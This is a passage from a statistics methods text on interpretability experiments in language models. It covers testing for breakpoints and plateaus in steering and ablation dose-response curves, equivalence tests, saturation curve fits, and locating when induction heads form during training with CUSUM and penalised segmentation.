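Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, describes a faster method for large data sets and several breakpoints. It starts from a guess for κ, fits a line on each side without requiring them to meet, and moves the guess to the point where the two lines cross. If γ is the gap between the lines at the old guess (a different quantity from the slope γ above), the update is

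κ_new = κ_old + γ/d.

The method repeats this until the gap disappears. For the Qwen neuron, a first guess of 1.5 moves to 2.68 and then to 2.39, where it stays. The method can settle on a breakpoint that is best only among nearby values, so Muggeo recommends trying several starting values. A fine grid search avoids this problem and takes almost no time with only a few doses.

A segmented fit can return a best breakpoint even when the curve has no sharp bend. The Qwen neuron's response is S-shaped. It rises faster between x = 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1, then levels off. The segmented fit misses the mean at x = 1 by 0.36 logits, about ten standard errors. Its breakpoint marks roughly where the curve flattens.

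### Testing for a break at an unknown position

The null hypothesis of no break is d = 0. Under it, the break position κ has no meaning, because every value of κ gives the same straight line. An ordinary F or likelihood-ratio test assumes that κ was fixed in advance, but the researcher has searched for the value that makes the bend look largest. Muggeo reports that ordinary tests then produce false positives three to five times as often as they should.

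Rewriting the hypothesis doesn't help. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) points out that in a similar changepoint problem, one can describe "no change" as a change at the very end of the range, but then the size of the change becomes the meaningless parameter.

At layer 8 of the Llama sweep on injected concepts, detection accuracy was 50.6, 51.5, 53.0, 54.2 and 59.0% at strengths 1 to 5, which looks like a bend near strength 4. If each mean has an independent standard error of 1 point, as in the earlier calculations, the estimated change in slope is 1.33 standard errors from zero for a break at strength 2, 1.76 at strength 3 and 2.28 at strength 4. An ordinary test for a break at strength 4 gives p = 0.023. But if the true curve were straight, the largest of the three values would exceed the usual cutoff of 1.96 more than 10% of the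 time, so the correct cutoff is about 2.3.

Robert Davies derived an upper limit on the correct p-value in 1987. Let M be the largest test statistic and V the sum of the absolute changes in the statistic from one candidate position to the next. Then

p ≤ Φ(−M) + V e^(−M²/2) / √(8π),

where Φ(−M) is the ordinary one-sided p-value. The second term is the price of the search. For a test in either direction, M and V use absolute values and the researcher doubles the result. At layer 8, M is 2.28 and V is 0.95, so the limit is 0.051, more than twice the ordinary p-value. The formula assumes a known standard error, and Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended it to linear models in which the data must supply one.

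Supremum tests also use the largest statistic, but compare it with the distribution that maximum has when there is no break. In *chngpt*, Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) simulate this distribution from the correlations between the statistics at different positions. In their checks with 250 observations, the tests gave false positives 4.7 to 5.8% of the time for hinge and segmented curves. Candidate breaks must be kept away from the ends of the range, because otherwise the largest statistic can grow without limit even when nothing changes (*A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter*, 2015).

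A bootstrap serves the same purpose with fewer assumptions. *How Does Financial Development Affect Reductions in Carbon Emissions in High-Energy Industries?*, an applied economics paper, uses a version by Hansen for its threshold tests. For an intervention sweep, the researcher can adapt the bootstrap used to test the largest drop between two doses. They shift the scores so that the mean at each dose lies on a fitted straight line, instead of making the curve flat. They then resample prompts as before and search each new sample for the best breakpoint among the same positions as in the original search. The p-value is the share of samples in which the breakpoint improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data.

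Another approach is to average over the candidate hinge positions. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, showed that the usual proofs of optimal power for standard tests don't apply to this problem, and derived tests with proven optimal power. *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) recommends a simpler pseudo-score test, which replaces the hinge term with its average over these positions. Its statistic is approximately normal even in modest samples, so researchers can also use it to plan sample sizes.

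On the layer 8 data, with strengths 2, 3 and 4 as candidates, the averaged test gives 2.00 standard errors and p = 0.045. For five evenly spaced doses, this average is exactly the contrast that tests for a quadratic curve. A significant result is therefore evidence that the response is not straight, but a smooth curve would produce it as readily as a sharp bend.

### Confidence intervals for the breakpoint

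If a break exists, the estimate of κ is approximately normally distributed in large samples. Hahn, Banerjee and Sen (2025), in *Parameter Estimation and Inference in a Continuous Piecewise Linear Regression Model*, prove a version of this result for two lines or planes that meet. Muggeo computes the standard error of κ as the standard error of the gap divided by the absolute change in slope, |d|, so a slight bend is hard to locate even when it is clearly present.

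Muggeo's main example is the log-odds of Down syndrome by mother's age. The estimated break is at 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.7. The slope before the break is −0.013 per year, with a 95% interval from −0.049 to 0.022, and the slope after it is 0.26. Even at the steepest end of that interval, the left slope is less than a fifth as steep as the estimated right slope, which supports a nearly flat start. If the researcher fixes the left slope at zero, the standard error of the break falls to 0.55. But a researcher who claims there is a switch has to show that the start is flat, and fixing the slope at zero would assume part of that conclusion.

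These intervals assume that the true curve consists of two lines. Fong and colleagues provide wider intervals that remain valid even if it doesn't. In their study of HIV transmission from mothers to children, the risk began to fall at an antibody level of 7.4, with an interval from 5.5 to 8.2.

In a short sweep, the normal approximation can fail. At layer 8, every breakpoint from strength 4 up to 5 fits equally well, because only one dose lies beyond it and the second line can always pass through that point. The same is true of every breakpoint between strengths 1 and 2. An alternative is a rough 95% interval containing every breakpoint that fits nearly as well as the best one (a likelihood-ratio statistic at most 3.84 lower). At layer 8 this interval covers the whole range from 1 to 5, so the break cannot be located from these data.

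Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, studied a security leak in which one user of a shared model can tell from response times what another has recently asked. In 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much other traffic overlapped with the measurement and looked for an overlap at which the leak weakened. The estimated break was at zero overlap, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.113. Abu Bakar had required the interval to lie inside the tested range before claiming a threshold there. Because this interval touched the lower edge, Abu Bakar concluded that the leak weakens when any other traffic is present, though a break at a very small overlap remains possible.

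### Choosing doses to separate a line, a hinge and a curve

A segmented line has four parameters: a, b, d and κ. Fitting one to the five doses in the natural range of the ablation study leaves one degree of freedom to check the fit, compared with two for a quadratic and three for a straight line. The three doses of the original fit are too few to estimate a segmented line. More prompts make each mean more precise but don't add points to the curve. Ahmad and colleagues could gain degrees of freedom by fitting true and false statements together with a shared breakpoint and shared slopes, which would use five parameters for ten means.

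The table compares three invented responses. The dose is the percentage of the way from λ = 1 to λ = −1, and the response is a percentage of the full effect.

| Dose | Straight line | Hinge at 30% | Smooth curve (square of the dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 29 | 25 |
| 65 | 65 | 50 | 42 |
| 75 | 75 | 64 | 56 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

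The line is easy to tell from the hinge and the smooth curve at doses between 15 and 50. The hinge and the curve differ by at most 9 points, and they differ most at the bend and halfway up the rising part.

Suppose the true curve is the hinge and the researcher uses doses of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. An 80% chance of rejecting a straight line requires a standard error of about 7% of the full effect for each mean. Rejecting every quadratic curve as well requires a standard error of about 3%, which takes more than five times as many prompts. Moving the doses to 0, 15, 30, 65 and 100 reduces the number of prompts needed by about a third.

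The researcher rarely knows where the bend is, so it makes sense to locate it roughly with a coarse sweep, then run a second sweep with new prompts and at least three doses on each side of the bend. Three are necessary because any two points lie on a straight line. Testing whether a response starts flat also requires doses close to the unmodified model, perhaps 2, 5 and 10%. The smallest intervention in the ablation study was 25%.

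Its means are already precise enough to compare a hinge with a quadratic. For Qwen's strongest opposing neuron, the standard error at full inversion is about 1% of the range. Fitting both curves to the existing five doses would show which better describes each of the strongest components, although it could not detect a very early bend.

### Does every real mechanism have a threshold?

The graded response criterion requires a visible threshold on the grounds that real mechanisms have one. The ablation study is good evidence against this requirement. Most of the 68 components respond without any clear flat start, and there are several reasons to think that their responses are real:

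- The size of the slope correlates with how closely the core's output weights match the component's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). Calculating this match requires no intervention.
- The strongest components respond in similar ways in the base models, before instruction training.
- In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues tested a published circuit that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach had a reliable, roughly linear response. None of the heads that it could not reach had a reliable slope.

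A criterion that requires a threshold to be visible in an ordinary sweep would reject most of these components. Even if each has a small threshold below the 25% dose, an ordinary sweep would not show it.

The choice of response variable can also create a threshold. In Llama, the margin in favour of "true" on true statements falls by 2.07, 2.27, 2.48 and 2.70 logits over four equal dose steps. This is close to a straight line, but the average margin crosses zero between the first and second steps, so a plot of the model's answers would show little change at first and then a sudden switch from "true" to "false".

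Some mechanisms may still have real thresholds. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the undamaged model and start working only after an ablation. They studied a single task and chose components with a clear connection to words about truth, so they could have missed such backups. In GPT-2 Small, one head's response fell and then rose, but it became nearly straight when they also intervened on a second head that passes much of the signal to the first. A bend in one component's curve can therefore come from another component.

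Researchers could be asked to report the slope near dose zero, with its confidence interval, instead of having to show a threshold. A slope close to zero followed by a reliable break would support a switch. A clearly non-zero slope would be evidence against a switch but not against the mechanism.

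## Perturbations that seem to do nothing: how to show a plateau

Small perturbations to a language model's activations often hardly change its output. Interpretability researchers call this flat start to the response curve an activation plateau. Responses also often level off at high doses after rising. Either flat stretch on a plot can come from noisy data or the measurement scale, so a claim of flatness needs its own test.

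### Flat regions around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gave an early report of the effect in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token extracts of web text and rotated the last token's activation near the start of the network towards a random direction. They kept the activation's length constant, so the dose is an angle from 0 to 180°. The response was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones.

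When real activations were perturbed, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°. As a control, Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the KL divergence rose immediately. Moving a real activation towards another real one also seemed to take effect at smaller angles than moving it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this difference because a follow-up study suggested that the choice of random directions could explain much of it.

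Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated linearly between the activations of two prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how far the final activation had moved at 50 points along each line. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical curve was flat, rose steeply, then flattened again. The rise was sharper in larger models and with more training, and the curve was nearly straight in untrained models.

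For pairs such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was also close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in one stable region. But they divided each curve by its total change, so every curve ends at 1, however much the pair's outputs differ. A straight line on this scale may represent a change too small to matter. Judging whether a response is flat requires the absolute size of the change, which these curves don't show.

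### Why a smooth curve can look like a threshold

Part of the flat start in the GPT-2 experiment comes from measuring the response as KL divergence, which is zero without a perturbation and can never be negative. Any smooth curve must therefore have a slope of zero at that point. For small doses, the KL divergence grows with the square of the dose, as cross-entropy does in the steering theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. A quadratic that reaches its full height at 180° is still below 5% of that height at 40°, even though it has no threshold.

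This makes the 40° figure alone weak evidence of a threshold. A flat start is more informative on the measure Janiak and colleagues used, the distance between activations, because that distance normally grows in proportion to a small dose. The rule can't explain why real and artificial activations behaved differently, since it applies to both.

Researchers can check whether a plateau is real by repeatedly halving the dose. A proportional effect halves each time, and a quadratic one falls to a quarter. With a true threshold, the effect disappears below some dose. Plotting the square root of the KL divergence also helps, because it turns a quadratic start into a straight line.

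### Newer tests with better controls

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the flat region is narrower in directions that carry meaning. They built contrastive directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by subtracting the average activation of one set from that of the other. They then rotated activations from 30 short extracts of web text towards each direction and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved.

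In Gemma-2-9B, activations left the flat region sooner along directions for wealth and gender than along random ones. At every angle, these directions produced a larger response than random ones in at least 63% of the extracts, and the median difference was reliably above zero. The random directions ignored how activations normally vary, and the GPT-2 experiments had shown that such directions are a weak baseline.

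A stricter test compares pure directions with mixtures of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise the result in an exponent p. If p is 2, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions takes effect at the same angle as either direction alone, and if p is larger, the mixture needs a larger angle.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
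| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Differences between unmatched activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The 318 contrastive pairs came from only 33 directions, so the right unit of replication is the direction, and the intervals were computed by resampling directions rather than pairs. The average p was also above 2 for contrastive directions in five other models. The effect is small, though, since with p = 2.42 the sine of the angle has to be only about 6% larger for an equal mixture than for a pure direction.

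The paper's "plateau-breaking angle" is the angle at which the response passes half of the largest response along the less sensitive of the two directions. A response that rises in a straight line also passes that level, so the angle cannot show that a plateau exists or where one ends. It is still useful for comparing directions.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the output of a few layers changes as an activation of constant length moves around a circle. Real activations lay on plateaus, where the output changed slowly. Artificial activations with realistic statistics did too, so a flat neighbourhood is not unique to real activations. In the GPT-2 experiment, such artificial activations did not lie on plateaus, but that experiment used a different model and measured the final output.

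The speed usually rose to a peak on a path between two real activations, whereas two artificial activations usually shared a single slow region. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Finlayson and colleagues also used these regions to set steering strengths. To make a model switch from English to Chinese, they chose each token's strength to place its activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On web text not used for tuning, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. This modest gain is evidence that the regions affect behaviour.

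### Equivalence tests

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the common mistake of calling two results the same because the difference between them is not significant.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is too large to ignore. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that will count as no difference. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* traces to Schuirmann and Westlake and which is standard for showing that two drug formulations are interchangeable. If d is the measured difference between two doses and se is its standard error, the procedure is:

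1. Test whether the true difference is below m. This test succeeds at the 5% level if (m − d)/se is above 1.64.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −m. This test succeeds if (m + d)/se is above 1.64.
3. Claim equivalence only if both succeed. The p-value is the larger of the two.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.64 × se, to lie between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level.

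In the Llama experiment on injected concepts, detection accuracy at layer 0 was 94.1% at strength 2 and 97.3% at strength 5. If we assume each mean has a standard error of 1 point, the difference of 3.2 points has a standard error of 1.41 and a 90% interval from 0.9 to 5.5. The interval extends past 5, so these results don't show a plateau within a margin of 5 points (p = 0.10).

With a margin of 6 points, the same data would establish equivalence (p = 0.02), even though the difference is significant in an ordinary test (also p = 0.02). These results are compatible because accuracy rises between the two strengths, but by less than 6 points.

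Suppose each accuracy came from 100 independent trials. The standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, and the ordinary test would give p = 0.26. The 90% interval would run from −1.5 to 7.9 points, which extends beyond the 5-point margin, so the data would not establish a plateau, though a researcher might report one because of the p-value. If the measured difference stayed the same, the experiment would need about 700 independent trials at each strength to bring the interval within the margin.

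The margin needs a justification from outside the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where patients begin to feel "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Few steering experiments have such a natural benchmark. The margin could instead be the amount by which harmless changes move the response, such as the 3 to 4 points by which Khan and colleagues found that rewording prompts moved refusal rates. It could also be a fixed share of the total rise. At layer 0, for example, a tenth of the rise from strength 1 to strength 5 is 3.8 points.

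### Every pair of doses on the plateau

A plateau over several doses requires every pair of those doses to be equivalent. The table reports these tests for strengths 2 to 5 at layer 0, with a 5-point margin and the same assumed standard error of 1 point.

| Strengths | Difference (points) | 90% interval | TOST p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 0.005 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 0.005 |
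| 4 and 5 | 0.4 | −1.9 to 2.7 | below 0.001 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 5.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 and 5 | 3.2 | 0.9 to 5.5 | 0.10 |

All three neighbouring pairs pass, but the range as a whole does not. Testing only neighbours would let a steady climb pass as a plateau if each step was small.

If the researcher specified the whole range in advance, the six tests need no correction, because when the claim is false, at least one pair truly differs by the margin or more, and that pair passes at most 5% of the time. A researcher who searches for the pairs that pass does need a correction. *An equivalence test between features lists, based on the Sorensen–Dice index*, a genetics paper, uses Holm's method, which compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the first four pairs in the table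 still pass after Holm's correction. They include every pair among strengths 3, 4 and 5, so the data support a plateau over that range.

Plateaus that span more doses are harder to establish. If the true curve is exactly flat and the margin is 5 points, an 80% chance of showing the plateau requires a standard error of about 1.2 points per mean for two doses and about 1 point for four. Using the same prompts at every dose also helps.

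### Flat accuracy and rising logits

Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the measured response. Hahami and colleagues found that injection at layer 0 shifted the logit difference between YES and NO by 1.65 on average over the five strengths and by 3.19 at strength 5. If the shift had been level from strength 2 onwards, it would have needed to be about −4.5 at strength 1 to produce that average, which is implausible because accuracy at strength 1 was above chance. The shift must have kept growing while accuracy approached its ceiling of 100%.

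The same problem affects tests of whether a perturbation is harmless. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), every model answered simple control questions perfectly until the noise passed some strength. The paper uses this check to find doses at which a model can still follow a question, and it is a good way to do that. But the margin between the right answer and the others could have been shrinking while accuracy stayed perfect. The true error rate could also be above zero, since 100 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a rate as high as about 3%.

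### Fitting a curve that levels off

Instead of testing pairs of doses, researchers can fit a curve with an upper limit. Three common choices are:

- **Hinge:** y = a + b × min(x, κ). The response rises in a straight line up to the bend κ and is flat from there.
- **Emax:** y = a + E_max × x/(x + ED₅₀). This is the Hill equation with n = 1, and ED₅₀ is the dose that gives half of the maximum effect.
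- **Logistic:** y = a + E_max/(1 + e^(−(x − c)/w)). The response starts slowly, is steepest at the midpoint c and then levels off. The width w sets how gradual the rise is.

Only the hinge has an exactly flat stretch. An Emax curve reaches 90% of its maximum effect at nine times ED₅₀ and never reaches 100%, so a good Emax fit doesn't show that the tested doses include a plateau.

The upper limit is hard to estimate when few doses lie above the bend. In a hinge fit, it is essentially the average of the means beyond κ. If there is only one such mean, the estimated limit passes through it and nothing tests whether the curve is flat there. An Emax fit can report a limit with no data near it at all. These three invented curves all start from zero, and their limits are 70, 100 and 150:

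| Dose | Limit 70 | Limit 100 | Limit 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| 50 | 62.7 | 83.3 | 111.9 |

Up to dose 5, the curves differ by at most about 2 points, so telling them apart with a sweep that stops there would require very precise estimates of the means.

*Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) proposes a simple check on whether the range was wide enough:

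r = [f(x_max) − f(x_max/2)] / f(x_max),

where f is the fitted curve and x_max the highest dose. This is the share of the final response that the curve gained over the last doubling of the dose. For the curve with a limit of 100, r is 0.40 at dose 5, which means that it is still climbing. It falls to 0.05 only at dose 180.

In steering experiments, the choice of curve can also change the result. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted logistic curves to test whether models need a different steering strength as agents than in chat. Pinto required at least five doses that covered a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of sweeps from an earlier study met this requirement. Even with suitable sweeps, the size of the estimated midpoint shift varied by up to a factor of three between families of curves, although its direction stayed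 the same.

One of Pinto's fits failed because the response did not level off. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response climbed to 0.995 at dose 30 and dropped to about zero at dose 43, after the text had become incoherent. A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so the fit described the fall and put the midpoint at 37. Judged by that midpoint, the agent seemed to need a dose 20 units higher than the chat model. But the agent's response first reached one half at a dose 3.6 units lower than the chat model's. Pinto excluded the 20-unit shift, which would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

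### The smallest effective dose

A flat start raises the question of where the effect begins. Toxicologists often compare each dose with a control group. *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates* points out that running these comparisons separately makes no allowance for their number. The statistician D. A. Williams solved this in the early 1970s with a step-down test that assumes the response never falls:

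1. Fit an isotonic curve to the means of the doses above zero.
2. Subtract the control mean from the fitted value at the highest dose and divide by the standard error of the difference.
3. If the result exceeds the critical value (about 1.76 for six doses in large samples), move to the next lower dose.
4. Stop at the first dose that fails. The smallest effective dose is the last one that passed.

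The fixed order keeps the risk of error at 5%. If a dose has no effect, no smaller dose has one either, so the first error can occur at only one point.

In the invented sweep on subject–verb agreement, accuracy was 62.1% without steering and 63.0%, 65.4% and 69.2% at doses 0.5, 1 and 2. With 500 questions per dose, the smallest effective dose is 2. If the accuracies stayed the same, the smallest effective dose would fall to 1 with 5,000 questions per dose and to 0.5 with 50,000. If accuracy initially rises quadratically with dose, ever larger experiments could lower the smallest effective dose indefinitely.

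To estimate an onset threshold, the researcher subtracts the largest effect they consider negligible, say 2 points, from each difference before dividing by the standard error. With 5,000 questions, dose 2 passes this test. Dose 1 is undecided because its measured effect, 3.3 points, is above 2 but not by enough to pass. With 50,000 questions, dose 1 passes too, and the upper limit on the effect at dose 0.5 is 1.4 points, so only the larger experiment shows that the effect exceeds 2 points at dose 1 but not at dose 0.5.

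Williams's test works poorly for steering when the highest doses break the model. If the response collapses at those doses, the test can stop at its first step without identifying any effective dose. Researchers should use a separate measure, such as coherence, to decide where the usable range ends before running the test.

### Does a plateau mark a real mechanism?

A transformer's output levels off at extreme strengths for any steering vector, because the model rescales the residual stream so that only its direction affects the logits. Mechanistic Validity, however, counts a visible plateau as a sign that the intervention has saturated a specific computation, under its graded response criterion.

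Suppose the vector is at right angles to the activation and, at dose 1, has the same length. Dose 1 then turns the activation by 45°, dose 5 by 79° and dose 10 by 84°, so doubling the dose from 5 to 10 adds less than 6°. A random vector would produce the same levelling off. The rotation experiments on activation plateaus avoid this problem because they keep the length constant. Finlayson and colleagues chose circles partly because straight paths had been hard to interpret at large lengths, where some models' layers just add a constant.

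Saturation can even produce a flat line when the intervention has a strong effect. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a large dose can make the model pick one answer letter, whichever action it stands for. Researchers often swap the letters between trials so that a preference for "A" does not look like a preference for one action. If steering makes the model always answer "A", it chooses each action in half of the trials. The average then stays at 50% at every saturated dose, and the intervention seems to do nothing.

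Requiring a plateau also pushes researchers towards unnatural doses. In the ablation study by Ahmad and colleagues, most responses levelled off only beyond the natural range, so these components would fail the requirement unless researchers tested them beyond that range.

Flat regions around real activations are better evidence of something the model has learned, since they are absent before training. The mechanism behind them is less clear. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested error correction, in which the network suppresses small amounts of noise on features that should be inactive. A commenter on their post objected that any model that behaves correctly should have plateaus, because the right answer rarely depends on small variations in the input. Heimersheim replied that this predicts the flat region without explaining how the network produces it. When Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed layer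 12 instead of layer 2, real and random activations no longer differed, so the final conversion to probabilities was probably not the cause.

A plateau may occur because later layers undo the perturbation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider general robustness unrelated to individual features. A flat curve is consistent with all of these explanations.

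A plateau at high doses is more informative if the researcher repeats the sweep with random vectors of the same length. If those curves level off at the same dose, the cause is probably the network's normalisation or the response scale. If only the chosen vector's curve levels off, while the logits can still change and perplexity is still rising, saturation of a specific computation becomes a more likely explanation.

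## Induction heads during training: how to locate an abrupt change

If a text mentions "Priya Venn" and later "Priya" again, a trained language model will usually predict "Venn". Much of this ability comes from induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head uses the output of another head in an earlier layer, which stores a record of the preceding token at each position. At the second "Priya", the induction head attends to "Venn", whose record matches the current token, and raises the logit of "Venn".

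In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They reported that induction heads form during a short window early in training, when the models also gain most of their ability to learn from context. They measured this ability as the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. Barez and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

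The ordered axis is now training time instead of dose, and the claim is about a changepoint in level or slope.

### Experiments that move the change

Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform the function of both heads. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the abrupt change, then acquired in-context learning, and the change came earlier in deeper models. This is better evidence of a causal link than two curves that rise together.

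In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and used gradients to estimate how strongly each training sample promoted a given head. They then trained the models again, either ignoring the gradients of the most influential samples (up to about 10% of the total) or showing those samples twice. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them sped up their formation. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Scores eventually reached similar levels in all conditions, so the samples mainly affected the timing.

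In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked better than random ones. When they masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, the heads' score still kept rising. These results are good evidence that no special batch of data triggers the change. They conclude that the heads form by steady accumulation, and that the transition happens once the number of training tokens passes a critical threshold. The experiments support steady accumulation but do not test for a threshold.

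Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified two-layer transformer to predict the label of one item from a list of item–label pairs. They proved that, under their assumptions, training changes only 19 combinations of the weights, and found that three of these make up the induction head. When they trained only those three, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly earlier. In theory, the three emerge in a fixed order, and the total time they take to emerge grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple the time.

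### How these studies set the date

Most studies date the change by the prefix-matching score. Researchers show the model a random sequence twice and measure the head's average attention to the token that came after the current token's first appearance. Chen and colleagues start the window where this score rises above a noise floor of about 0.1 and end it where the score reaches 0.4 to 0.5. In their smallest model, the score rises steeply from about step 1,200 to step 2,000. At Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step, that is 2.5 to 4.2 billion tokens, close to the original window.

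Muşat and colleagues define emergence as the first time a parameter exceeds ½. In their experiments, they lowered this cutoff to 0.1 for the two parameters that the theory predicts will emerge last. The lower cutoff makes the emergence times of those two parameters earlier, which works against the predicted order, so it does not explain why the experiments agreed with the theory. But times measured at 0.1 are not comparable with times measured at ½.

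*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) compares two rules for locating an abrupt change. One picks the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at which the slope increases most. The other picks the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a limit. Aoyama and Wilcox prefer the second rule because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations. The choice of measure matters too. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), earlier studies of one small model tracked the same circuit with different measures, some based on attention and loss and others on how strongly the two heads' weights connect.

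A fixed limit on the change between neighbouring checkpoints is riskier. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) flags a transition in an image classifier whenever a measure of class separation moves by more than 5% of its starting value in any layer from one epoch to the next. A steady climb of 6% per epoch would count as a transition at every epoch. Noise also triggers the rule more often in deeper networks. If random changes had a standard deviation of 2% and were independent across layers, they would trigger it in 12% of epochs with 10 measured layers and 46% with 50.

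### The CUSUM statistic for one change

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic compares the average before a possible change with the average after it. For a series of n values and a change after position k,

C(k) = √(k(n − k)/n) × |mean after k − mean up to k| / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The square root accounts for the number of values on each side. The estimated changepoint is the k with the largest C(k).

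Here is an invented series of prefix-matching scores, in hundredths, at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. We assume the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 2.

| Checkpoint | Score | C for a change after this checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 22.1 |
| 6 | 25 | 22.3 |
| 7 | 39 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 42 | 14.2 |
| 9 | 40 | 10.5 |
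| 10 | 44 | – |

If nothing changed, the largest of the nine statistics would exceed 2.8 at most 5% of the time, so the series clearly changes, but the location of the change is less clear. The statistic is almost the same whether the series is split after checkpoint 5 or after checkpoint 6, because the score of 25 fits neither the lower scores before it nor the higher scores after it. Other rules widen the range of possible locations. The slope increases most at checkpoint 5, the score first exceeds 20 at checkpoint 6, and it first exceeds 30 at checkpoint 7.

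### Several changes and the penalty

Binary segmentation applies CUSUM repeatedly. It splits the series where the statistic is largest, then does the same within each part until no part has a statistic above the critical value. Here it first splits after checkpoint 6. In the left part, separating the score of 25 from the five scores before it gives a statistic of 6.8, so the method splits again after checkpoint 5. No further split has a statistic above the critical value.

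The method can miss a short bump because the rise and fall partly cancel when the data is split at a single point. For a bump two checkpoints long in the middle of ten, the largest CUSUM statistic is less than half what it would be if the bump were compared directly with the other eight checkpoints. This matters for induction heads because their formation shows up in the overall training loss only as a small bump.

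An exact search avoids the problem by comparing whole segmentations. It minimises

Σ (yₜ − mean of its segment)² + β × (number of changes),

where the sum runs over all checkpoints. Each extra change reduces the squared error, so without the penalty β the best segmentation would give every checkpoint its own segment. A change is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by more than β.

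| Changes | Best positions | Squared error | Chosen if β is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2,196 | 1,984 and infinity |
| 1 | after 6 | 212 | 188 and 1,984 |
| 2 | after 5 and 6 | 25 | 10 and 188 |
| 3 | after 5, 6 and 9 | 15 | 5 and 10 |

A common penalty is β = 2σ² ln n, which is 18.4 here and selects two changes. If the researcher underestimates σ, the penalty is too small and the fit starts to include changes that are only noise.

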